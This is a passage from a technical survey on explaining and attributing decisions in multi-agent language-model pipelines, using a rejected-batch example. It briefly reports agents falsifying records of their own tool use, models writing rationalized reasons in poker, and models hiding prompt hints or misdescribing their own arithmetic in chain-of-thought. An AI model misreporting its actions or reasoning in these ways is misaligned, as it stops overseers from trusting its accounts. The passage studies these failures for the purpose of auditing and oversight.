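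The report acknowledges that the investigators relied heavily on AI and could not check everything by hand. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because about 7% contained small-scale tests in which agents had falsified records of their own tool use.

### When there is no single culprit

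All accuracy figures for failure attribution treat an expert's label as the correct answer, but the experts were often unsure. The Who&When annotators marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain and settled them by discussion. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between independent labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent responsible for the failure and 0.64 for the step. Some answers scored as wrong may therefore be defensible.

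The two benchmarks also assign blame differently. Suppose the company adds a checker that compares every date with its source, and the checker overlooks the misread date. Under the Who&When definition, the records agent is responsible because correcting its step would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. An explanation should mention both, since the company might want to improve either module.

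The problem of backups also arises when two agents make independent mistakes and either one is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the records agent and the archive agent both misread the expiry date, and the analyst flags the batch if either copy shows a lapsed certificate. Liao and colleagues' definition corrects one step and lets the rest of the run proceed, so neither reading counts as decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition also corrects the later steps, so the earlier reading counts as decisive. The engineer could get either answer from the same log, but the useful finding is that both readings were wrong.

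Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, look for several related errors instead of assuming a single culprit. They start with runs in which people have labelled the errors by type. They draw a link from one type to another if the first usually comes earlier and makes the second more likely.

For example, suppose a company has 100 labelled runs. A misread document occurs in 40 of them, and 30 of those 40 also contain a wrong conclusion. Only 12 of the other 60 runs do. The wrong conclusion is therefore 75% − 20% = 55 percentage points more common after a misreading. If the misreading came first in 27 of the 30 runs with both errors, the order score is 0.9. EDGE combines the two numbers into a weight for the link:

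√(0.9 × 0.55) ≈ 0.70.

A link like this could still be a coincidence or have a common cause, such as unusually difficult documents. Hou and colleagues therefore tested some links by repairing the first error and checking whether the second disappeared. To analyse a run, a language model first lists the errors it sees, then looks for others that the links suggest. If it finds a misread date, for example, it checks for a wrong conclusion later in the run.

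On one set of question-answering runs, EDGE raised GPT-oss-120B's score for naming the right error types from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100, and its score for getting both type and location right from 4.6 to 9.5. On a set of software tasks, the second score was zero with and without EDGE. Hou and colleagues built the links from all the labelled runs, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. Because the links describe what tends to happen across many runs, the engineer can use them to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the misread date caused the wrong conclusion in this run.

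Finally, we can learn little about successful runs from failed ones. Who&When, LongRCA and TraceElephant test attribution only on failures, and a decisive error exists only if the run failed. If the certificate really had lapsed, the rejection would be correct and there would be no decisive error to find, but the supplier could still ask for the reason. CoLFA's rules and METR's matching of writers to readers could help, because both follow information between agents without needing to start from an error. However, Luo and colleagues tested CoLFA's rules only on failed runs, and METR studied a single incident, so it is unclear how many of the links behind a correct verdict either method would recover.

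## Testing a link by changing or removing a module's contribution

Neither a trace nor a reconstructed graph proves that the analyst used the two dates. To test for a causal link directly, the engineer needs an intervention, which is a deliberate change followed by a rerun. For example, the engineer could replace 3 March with 3 April in the analyst's input.

### The rerun test

One rerun is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, partly because the provider's calculations change slightly with the number of requests it processes together. The engineer therefore has to compare two sets of runs:

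1. Take the trace and keep everything before the analyst's step exactly as it was.
2. Rerun the analyst and the writer with nothing changed, for example 20 times.
3. Change one item in the analyst's input and rerun both modules another 20 times.
4. Compare how often the system rejects the batch in each set.

If it rejects the batch in 19 of the 20 unchanged runs and 2 of the 20 changed ones, the date clearly matters. If the counts are 14 and 12, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so it could easily be due to chance.

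The result also depends on what the engineer changes. Several changes together reveal more than one.

| Change to the analyst's input | If the analyst compares the dates | Explanation this helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March becomes 3 April | It stops flagging the batch | It flags every batch from this supplier |
| 3 March becomes 5 March | It still flags the batch | It reacts to any change of date |
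| "3 March" becomes "the third of March" | It still flags the batch | It reacts to the wording |

Deleting the date is harder to interpret. If the analyst is instructed to treat a missing date as a missing certificate, it will flag the batch with or without the message. The engineer might then conclude that the date played no part, although the analyst did use it in the original run. Changing the date in the message may also have no effect if the analyst can read the original date in the certificate file, so the engineer has to change it there too.

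Rerunning a live system can have side effects, such as sending the supplier a second rejection. Shah's demonstrations avoid this by replacing real tools with imitations that return fixed results.

Shah's own method usually starts by redrawing one decision, which means asking the same model to decide again from the same input. The rest of the run then continues. This can make an early step look important when a later step caused the change. For example, if the analyst wrongly flags half of all valid batches, redrawing the records agent's step also redraws the analyst's, so the verdict changes in half the runs even if the records agent writes the same date every time.

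The method therefore looks for the latest step where a new decision still changes the outcome. In this example, that is the analyst's step, because the writer would still reject the batch if it wrote a new draft. Shah tested the rule on artificial systems with known causes, where it found the right step. That is a sensible first check, but real runs are longer and their true causes are usually unknown.

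### Deleting one document at a time

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted documents to find out which ones a search agent needed. The agent answered 1,000 questions, searching Wikipedia up to four times for each. They deleted each paragraph it read, one at a time, and reran everything that followed, which gave 23,322 comparisons. They measured whether the final answer got worse, whether the next search found less useful material, and whether the agent needed more searches.

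One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The agent first found a paragraph naming the governor as Linda Lingle, then searched for her name and found a second paragraph that gave her party. The first paragraph does not mention a party, so it is not enough to answer the question. But an explanation that cited only the second paragraph would leave out why the agent searched for Lingle.

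About 37% of the paragraphs helped the agent by this measure, and nearly all of these were useless to a reader who saw them alone. The second finding is not very surprising, because only 3.3% of all the paragraphs helped such a reader. The 37% may be too high. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each deletion with a single original run, and answers were on average slightly better after a deletion. Some paragraphs may seem helpful only because the rerun happened to go worse.

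### Dividing credit between messages

Suppose the engineer scores each message by how much the verdict changes when that message is removed. The analyst needs both the expiry date (A) and the production date (B), so removing either one reverses the verdict. Each date scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, although there is only one verdict to explain. Shapley values, which SHAP uses, average each message's effect over every order in which the messages could arrive. This avoids the double counting and gives each date ½.

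Shah ran a similar test with an artificial failure that occurred only when two steps were both bad. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. Their sum was within 0.001 of the correct total, whereas scoring one step at a time gave too high a total.

Removal has the opposite problem when the archive agent sends a second copy of the expiry date (A′). A and A′ then each score 0, because removing one leaves the other in place. To find the Shapley values, the engineer lists the six orders in which the messages can arrive and notes which message completes the evidence in each.

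| Order of arrival | Message that completes the evidence |
|---|---|
| A, A′, B | B |
| A′, A, B | B |
| A, B, A′ | B |
| A′, B, A | B |
| B, A, A′ | A |
| B, A′, A | A′ |

B completes the evidence in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is ⅔. A and A′ each complete it in one order, so each has a value of ⅙.

| Situation | Method | A | A′ | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the expiry date | Removal | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
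| One copy of the expiry date | Shapley | ½ | – | ½ | 1 |
| Two copies of the expiry date | Removal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of the expiry date | Shapley | ⅙ | ⅙ | ⅔ | 1 |

The Shapley values give both copies credit, but they can still mislead someone who wants to know which facts mattered. The expiry date's total share falls from ½ to ⅓ just because a second agent repeated it, although the conclusion depends on the date as much as before. The engineer can avoid this by treating both copies as one item, which returns the scores to ½ and ½.

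### Calculating credit from recorded links

Calculating Shapley values takes many reruns. Ten messages have 1,024 possible subsets, and running each subset 20 times would take 20,480 runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) instead calculates them from a single run. A language model reads the trace and records which statements each agent created, kept or combined. A program then works out which sets of agents were enough to support each part of the answer.

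For the certificate run, the record would be "(A or A′) and B". With 1 for a message that is present and 0 for one that is missing, this becomes

A·B + A′·B − A·A′·B.

The last term subtracts the case with all three messages once, because the first two terms count it twice. The Shapley rule divides each term equally among the messages in it. B gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔, and A gets ½ − ⅓ = ⅙, the same values as before.

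Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions answered by three agents, and compared its results with Shapley values based on actual reruns. Its rank correlation with those values was 0.81, versus 0.58 for removing one agent at a time and 0.48 for asking a language model to judge the contributions directly. The method needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96. The setting suited the method because the agents worked on separate parts of each question and did not influence each other.

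In four more complicated systems, the researchers inserted false information into each agent's work and measured how much the result suffered. The calculated scores usually predicted the damage well, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for moderate and serious errors. But some agents that had contributed little could still ruin the result when their output was wrong.

The calculation's accuracy depends on the recorded links, which may include dates that the analyst cited but did not use. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which links to test than for replacing the test. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) uses it this way, planning a limited number of reruns based on a prediction of which events matter most.

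### Carrying credit back through a series of models

When modules exchange numbers, there is another way to save effort. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explain each model separately and then pass the credit backwards. Suppose a credit agency calculates a score, *s*, from two facts about a customer, and a bank combines it with a third fact:

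*s* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂

*d* = 3*s* + *x*₃

All three inputs are 1, and the comparison case, or baseline, has all inputs at 0. The score is then 3 and the bank's result is 10, compared with 0 for both in the baseline. The calculation has three steps:

1. The bank divides its 10 points between its own inputs. The score gets 3 × 3 = 9 and *x*₃ gets 1.
2. The agency divides its 3-point score in the same way. *x*₁ gets 2 and *x*₂ gets 1.
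3. The score received 9 points of credit for a change of 3, so the agency multiplies its own figures by 9 ÷ 3 = 3. *x*₁ ends up with 6 and *x*₂ with 3.

The final credits are 6, 3 and 1, which add up to the 10 points that needed explaining. The totals always match as long as each model's own explanation adds up correctly.

The firms do not have to reveal their models to each other. The bank tells the agency only how much credit the score received, and the agency returns the credit for each of its facts. But both firms must agree on the same baselines. The choice of baseline affects the answer, as Chen and colleagues found with a model that predicts deaths. For a 74-year-old man, age and sex mattered a lot when he was compared with the general population, but physical activity mattered much more when he was compared with other older men.

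One experiment applied the method to real credit data, with simulated fraud, credit and bank models. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the fraud and credit scores mattered. Passing that importance back through the fraud and credit models revealed facts behind the scores, such as how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account and when they had last fallen behind on a payment. In a test that hid the most important inputs, the method was competitive with ones that need access to all three models.

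The method can still hide offsetting reasons. Suppose the score is *s* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, the bank's result is 3*s*, and both inputs are again 1. The score is 0, the same as in the baseline, so the agency has no attribution to divide between the inputs and both get 0. A Shapley calculation on the whole system would give them +3 and −3. If a customer's long credit history cancelled out a missed payment, the explanation would mention neither.

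Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut does not guarantee all the properties of exact Shapley values, and suggest that exact methods or simpler models may be better for high-stakes decisions. The shortcut also works only when modules pass numbers to each other, so it cannot trace the effect of a sentence like "expired on 3 March" passed from one language model to another.

### Hiding one agent's material from the writer

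Slany and colleagues proposed a leave-one-out score in response to their explanation paradox, and it works with text. A language model writes an answer from all the material, then writes another with one agent's material hidden. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program calculates how similar the two lists are. The hidden agent's importance is 1 minus that similarity.

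They tested this on the 100 companies with the highest returns in 2016. The language model had to complete five tasks:

- compare the company and sector explanations equally
- compare them with a focus on the company
- compare them with a focus on the sector
- interpret only the company explanation
- interpret only the sector explanation

Hiding relevant material generally raised an agent's score, as it should. The sector agent tended to score lower than the company agent, and changing the task's focus only partly changed this. The two agents' scores also did not reliably add up to the effect of hiding both. Slany and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and say that overlapping material and the task's phrasing may distort the scores.

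More basically, similar wording is weak evidence of what the answer relied on. In one of their examples, a user asks about the publications of a researcher named Ina Marie. Hiding the entry with her name produces an answer that never mentions her, but the entry's importance score is only 0.05. In the certificate case, "made with a valid certificate" and "made without a valid certificate" differ by a few letters but lead to opposite decisions. Checking whether the verdict or a particular claim changed would be a better test.

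### Changing the reason but not the evidence

Modules often pass on a reason along with a conclusion. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) tested what effect the reason has. In the system it studied, a retriever found evidence, a reasoner proposed an answer with a written rationale, and a verifier gave the final answer and judged whether it was supported.

For 400 questions from three collections, they kept the evidence and the proposed answer the same and changed only the rationale. The verifier received one of five versions:

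- no rationale
- the original rationale
- a rewording with the same meaning
- a version with an important name, date, place or relationship replaced
- a version that pointed to a different answer

The table shows how often the verifier's output differed from its output with the original rationale. The first number in each cell is for the judgment of support and the second is for the answer.

| Rationale | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
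|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% / 2% | 3% / 1% | 4% / 3% |
| Reworded | 4% / 1% | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Detail replaced | 41% / 6.5% | 34% / 2% | 55% / 15% |
| Different answer implied | 42.5% / 12% | 35% / 9% | 51% / 30% |

False rationales changed the judgment of support far more often than the answer. Repeating the run with the original rationale changed the judgment in 1.5% of cases and the answer in 0.75%, so random variation cannot explain the difference. Leaving out the rationale changed the share of correct answers by at most one percentage point.

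The answer changed most often when the rationale pointed to a different one, especially on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell from 77% to 60%. Zhang and Wu suggest this is because many of its questions compare two things and have few possible answers. Elsewhere, the verifier could usually find the answer in the evidence and ignore the mistake in the rationale.

The verifier had already seen a proposed answer, which may have made it less likely to change the answer. When Zhang and Wu removed the proposed answer on HotpotQA, replacing a detail changed the answer in 13% of cases instead of 2%, but it still changed the judgment of support in 60%.

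Part of the effect came from instructing the verifier to check the rationale. When the instructions were only to judge whether the answer was supported, false rationales changed the judgment in 10% to 22% of cases and reworded ones in at most 2.5%. On HotpotQA, Zhang and Wu also tested the answer and the rationale with separate questions. With false rationales, the verifier marked the answer as supported by the evidence in 84% to 90% of cases, but the rationale as faithful in only 11% to 12%. Its overall judgment followed the rationale almost exactly, so "unsupported" can mean that the answer is right and the reason is wrong.

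In a manual check of 42 valid false rationales, the verifier still accepted the output in 16 cases. This matters outside the experiment too, because 11 of 100 unaltered rationales from the reasoner were unfaithful.

The effect of false rationales depended heavily on the verifier. On HotpotQA, they changed the judgment in 75% to 77% of cases with a Qwen model, 28% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2% to 8% with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 may have relied on the evidence and largely ignored the rationale. This would protect it from false rationales but also make the rationale a poor explanation of its judgment.

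Suppose the company adds a checker that receives the verdict and the analyst's reason along with both files. The engineer could change the reason from "the certificate lapsed six days before production" to "six days after production" and rerun the checker. If it still approves the rejection, it may have relied on the files or simply accepted the verdict. Either way, the company should not present the analyst's sentence as the reason the checker approved.

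### Following altered inputs through a run

An intervention can also change the steps leading to the answer. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026) altered the information that agents extracted from files, for example by swapping table columns or adding the kind of errors software makes when it reads a scan. They compared 614 altered runs with clean ones, using 32 tasks and three language models.

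For each pair, they compared the final answers and the paths, meaning the order in which the system chose agents and used tools.

| Path | Answer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | 40.3% |
| Changed | Changed | 39.9% |
| Same | Changed | 15.3% |
| Same | Same | 4.5% |

In one of the runs where only the path changed, symbols in a spreadsheet's number cells made the system take nine steps instead of three, but it reached the same answer as in the clean run. A test that compared only the answers would have detected no effect. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, although the clean run's answer may itself have been wrong.

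The 15.3% of runs with the same path and a different answer are the hardest to investigate. In one case, a watermark on an image led the system to leave fractions out of a list, but the system used the same agents and tools in the same order. Changing the expiry date to 3 April would probably have a similar effect. The two agents, the analyst and the writer would still run, and only their messages would differ. The engineer therefore has to compare the messages as well as the path.

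Mazhar and colleagues also recorded where the paths first separated. This shows where the alteration became visible, but not which file or earlier step it came from. To check for random variation, they repeated the clean version of 20 tasks five times. The paths were usually identical and differed by 5% on average, where 100% means completely different. Telling whether an alteration changed the answer requires a similar check of how often the answer varies without any alteration.

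### Questioning a driving simulator

In a system with many modules, someone also has to decide which changes to try. AXIS, which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, designed to explain self-driving cars, leaves this to a language model. The model has access to a driving simulator and can give it four commands:

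- **remove:** run the scene without a particular vehicle
- **whatif:** make a vehicle do something different
- **what:** report what a vehicle was doing at a particular time
- **add:** put another vehicle into the scene

In one scene, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. The model removes a vehicle that had cut in ahead, and the car stays in its lane. The model then keeps the car in its lane with the other vehicle present, and the car has to slow down. After up to ten rounds, the model combines the results into an explanation that the car changed lanes to avoid being held up.

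Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten scenes with five language models. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated how correct the explanations were and used them to predict each car's destination and next action. The table compares AXIS's explanations with those written from the original scene alone.

| Model | Correctness, from 1 to 5 | Destinations predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
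| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The correctness ratings rose for every model, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The AXIS scores come from whichever round Claude 3.5 rated highest, so AXIS had several chances to score well. Many of the differences are also small compared with their margins of error, and no humans rated the explanations.

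AXIS worked best when every vehicle behaved sensibly and was visible. When another driver behaved irrationally, the models mostly ignored that behaviour and never tried making a vehicle act irrationally. They also struggled with vehicles hidden from view. A similar tool for the certificate pipeline might change both dates but never test the case where the supplier had renewed the certificate, so the engineer should add tests for the assumptions in the record.

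### When nothing runs without a module

Zhu and colleagues object to scoring whole modules with Shapley values, arguing that most subsets of a pipeline's modules produce no meaningful result. They also say that the modules' effects multiply rather than add, so dividing the result into shares may make little sense.

One response is to skip the subsets that cannot work. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a stock-trading system with three analysts, three agents that form an outlook from the analyses, and a trader. If a decision needs the trader and at least one agent from each of the other groups, only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 subsets can produce a decision. Skipping the rest and reusing earlier outputs cut the number of model calls by over 80%. This saves computation but does not fully answer the objection, because someone still has to assign the skipped subsets a value.

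A better response is to keep every module running and change what it passes on. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replays a run up to the first turn of the agent under test, then replaces that agent's output with a neutral or masked message. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) keep all the agents and their instructions but block one channel between two agents. They run the original and altered systems five times each and compare the quality and consistency of the answers. Blocking one channel at a time still underrates duplicates, so the channels that carry A and A′ could both appear unnecessary.

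Replacing the message tests whether a particular fact made a difference, rather than how much a module contributes. The result depends on the replacement, since the analyst may respond differently to "3 April", "no date found" and an empty message. An engineer who reports that the expiry date mattered should therefore say what they replaced it with.

Well-chosen replacements also let the engineer find out how the analyst combined the dates, which a score of ½ for each date cannot show. For example, if the analyst ran on 10 March, it may have checked whether the certificate expired before production, or only whether it had expired by 10 March.

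| Expiry date | Production date | Analyst that compares the two dates | Analyst that checks only whether the certificate has expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 9 March | Flags | Flags |
| 3 April | 9 March | Does not flag | Does not flag |
| 3 March | 1 March | Does not flag | Flags |

We cannot distinguish the two analysts by changing only the expiry date, but we can by changing the production date to 1 March, because the certificate was still valid then.

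## Writing the explanation and checking it against the record

With reruns like these, the engineer can establish that the analyst compared the two dates, but the quality manager still has only "Reject: compliance risk" and the remark that the analyst flagged a risk. To give the manager a better explanation, the company can ask the last agent in the pipeline for its reasons or generate an explanation from the links in its records.

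### Asking the last agent

The writer is a language model, so it will answer any question about the verdict. But it received only the analyst's conclusion, so that is all it can accurately report. If the manager asks for more, the writer may give a reason that only sounds likely, such as a missing document. Zhu and colleagues add that the explanation depends on the questions a person asks, so two managers could get different accounts of the same verdict.

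*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents' stated reasons fit their decisions. Six language models played Texas Hold'em poker against each other and against five simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, the model wrote a short reason and recorded its intended action and the beliefs behind it. A rule-based program and a language model then audited 2,427 of these decisions, using facts such as the player's chance of winning. A reason counted as a rationalization if it contradicted the situation, was implausible or left out a belief that mattered.

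| Stage of the game | Decisions | Rationalizations found by the language model | Rationalizations found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cards yet | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Both auditors found more rationalization once there were shared cards and a longer history of bets to consider. The models wrote their reasons before they moved, so "rationalization" here doesn't have its usual meaning of a reason invented after the fact. It could also include sincere mistakes, since a model that misjudges its odds and bets accordingly has given its real reason, even though that reason contradicts the odds. The auditors were also less reliable in the later stages, so some of the increase may be auditor error.

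Poker is very different from checking certificates, but merging several reports is more like the later stages than the first. An agent that does this may therefore give its least reliable account of its reasons where an inference gap is most likely.

The players' recorded beliefs were more useful. Each model kept a profile of every opponent and read it before each move. When the researchers changed one number in a profile, such as the opponent's aggressiveness, the model changed its move in about a quarter of cases, and nearly 90% of those changes went in the expected direction. An engineer can run the same kind of test on any recorded input.

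A separate model that explains an agent's actions can also miss problems. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found that none of 30 explanations flagged a corrupted reading of electricity demand. They did not test whether a simple error detector would have caught it.

### The dispute over written reasoning

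The company would do better to ask the analyst, which had both dates. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the company could show this text to the quality manager. Researchers disagree about how well the text explains the answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that nobody should treat it as an explanation without further checks. They set four conditions for faithful reasoning:

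- Each step matters, so changing it can change the answer.
- The answer depends on the written reasoning and not on something else.
- The reasoning includes every important cause.
- The steps are sound, although a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning faithfully.

They review many cases where models fail these conditions. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually chose that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, measurements inside Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that it added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

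Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers involving chains of thought. It classified 21.7% as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. They repeated the experiment with suggested answers on three small models. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful because it did not mention the suggestion. But other tests often found that the same reasoning mattered. For one model, training it to forget a step changed its answer in at least half of the texts they could test.

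They also asked the models to try again. When the suggestion was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. When the suggestion was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, more attempts hardly raised that chance. These results support the distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning, but a quality manager normally reads only one explanation.

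The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model then predicts the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

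(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it closes 6 of the missing 20 points and scores 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models tested scored between 11% and 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answers. This suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning.

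However, the other models' explanations scored 28% to 33%, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit did not require inside knowledge. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations also led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking action, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

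The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues still want people to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all of it is faithful. Mayne and colleagues measured averages on questions with two possible answers, and caution that averages may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. The analyst's reasoning is therefore worth recording, but the company should check it before presenting it as the reason for the rejection.

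All three papers concern models that explain answers based on material they have read. The writer, however, never received the facts that decided the outcome. "The analyst flagged a risk" may be a faithful and complete explanation of what the writer did, while leaving out why the system rejected the batch. Neither asking the writer 16 times nor giving it perfect knowledge of its own reasoning would recover the expiry date, so the company has to give the writer the missing facts or take the explanation from the record.

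Checking the analyst's reasoning also requires the record. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that many methods for improving agents' reasoning compare several attempts or ask a critic, without checking whether the evidence available at the time supported each step. In the certificate pipeline, that evidence is the analyst's recorded input.

### Generating the explanation from recorded links

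If the company has recorded the links between claims, it can produce the text in four steps:

1. A program starts at the verdict and collects the claims, sources and assumptions behind it.
2. It selects the links that this reader needs.
3. A language model turns the selection into sentences, copying names, dates and expressions of uncertainty from the record.
4. A checker matches each sentence to an entry in the record, and each selected entry to a sentence.

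The last step matters because a language model can distort even an accurate record. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models may read too much into such material, leave out causal claims or invent them. They recommend strict instructions, a fixed output format and a verification step, but their opinion paper does not test these safeguards.

For example, the record may support the sentence "The supplier made the batch six days after its certificate expired." A model might turn this into "The supplier knowingly made the batch with an expired certificate." Checking each sentence against the record would catch "knowingly", because the record contains nothing about what the supplier knew. Looking for entries that no sentence mentions would catch omissions, such as an assumption or a smudged scan.

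The explanation is still no more reliable than the links it is based on, and these may include reasons that the analyst recorded but did not use.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

An explanation is easier to check when the evidence comes with it. Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet with three parts. The table shows their example of a flight-booking agent alongside what a packet for the rejected batch could contain.

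| Part | Airline booking | Rejected batch |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The steps of the run, with the agent's reasons for its actions | The two dates, how they combine and the assumption about renewals |
| Evidence and context | The user's request, tool calls, results and changes of plan | The certificate, the production log and the analyst's full input |
| Signs of reliability | Any rules of conduct the agent broke, and whether a replay gave consistent results | The smudged scan, and the result of rerunning the analyst with a different date |

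The packet's definition does not require a statement of how facts from different modules combine, so a company could attach the whole trace and still leave an inference gap. Companies should make that statement a required part of the explanation.

The study behind the packet supports checking traces more than it supports the packet itself. GPT-5 checked traces from 50 airline tasks against six rules. Inconsistent state tracking occurred in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, making it 2.7 times as common in failed runs. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others.

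These percentages match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Either way, both groups are small. In a second set of 33 web tasks, state-tracking problems were about equally common in failed and successful runs, but only two runs succeeded. Breaking a rule also doesn't always make a run fail. In the airline tasks, incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%).

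For the comparison with attribution methods, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each rule. They trained a simple model to predict success from these values and used SHAP to score the rules. SHAP ranked state tracking second, behind keeping to the user's goal, so it found a similar overall pattern. It could not show where a particular run went wrong because the six values contained no information about individual steps. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what is lost by condensing a run than of SHAP's limits.

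The trace checks could point to specific steps, but the study did not compare the checks' results with known causes of failure. It also did not test whether a packet helps a reader. Chaduvula and colleagues say their findings may not apply to coordination between several agents.

### Whether better displays help people find problems

Two user studies tested tools that organise the record for human readers. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows a run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions within it and the individual operations. Twelve developers each examined one failed run with DiLLS and another with a simplified version that showed only the logs. They had 20 minutes for each run.

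| Average result | DiLLS | Logs only |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.50 | 3.42 |

DiLLS was especially helpful for noticing poor plans and skipped actions, which require a reader to compare distant parts of a log. Participants also agreed with each other more when using DiLLS. Three people examined each run with each tool, and all three reported 58% of the failures found with DiLLS, compared with 20% of those found with the logs.

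Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so some of the additional failures may have been false alarms. DiLLS also marks steps as completed or failed, which may have led participants to the same steps whether or not the marks were right. It gets some of its information by asking the agents about their own progress, so it can have the same problems as self-reports.

After interviewing 12 practitioners, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed XAgen, a tool for people with different levels of AI experience. It turns the log into a flowchart, lets users comment on each module's output and uses a language model to judge whether each task succeeded. Eight people from the researchers' organisation used it to improve two faulty systems, one that designed webpages and one that wrote a review of research papers. They rated XAgen higher on understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction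 than raw logs combined with a commercial monitoring tool.

Participants liked the flowchart most and said the automatic judge helped them find which agent made an error. But the study did not measure how quickly or accurately they found errors, even though the researchers had deliberately configured the systems to produce poor output. One participant found the judge's comments sometimes more thorough than their own, and some participants copied its text into their instructions for the agents. Copying could save time when the judge is right, but it could also pass the judge's mistakes on to the agents.

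DiLLS therefore offers some evidence that people report more problems in the same time, while XAgen shows only that its participants found the work easier. Most participants in both studies had experience with AI systems, and all were looking for faults. Neither study tested the different task of a quality manager who wants to know why a correct verdict follows from two dates.

### Three explanations of the rejected batch

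Suppose again that the scan of the certificate is smudged and that no module looked for a renewal. The original explanation reads:

> Reject: compliance risk. The analyst flagged a risk.

A full chain would contain six entries:

1. The certificate appears to have expired on 3 March. The records agent read this from a smudged scan, and the issuer has not confirmed it.
2. The supplier made the batch on 9 March. The logistics agent took this from the supplier's production log.
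3. The system assumed that this certificate covers this batch.
4. The system assumed that nobody renewed the certificate before 9 March. No module looked.
5. Because 3 March comes before 9 March, the analyst concluded that the supplier made the batch without a valid certificate.
6. The company requires a valid certificate for every batch, so the writer's verdict was to reject this one.

The short version keeps the joining step and the main reasons for doubt:

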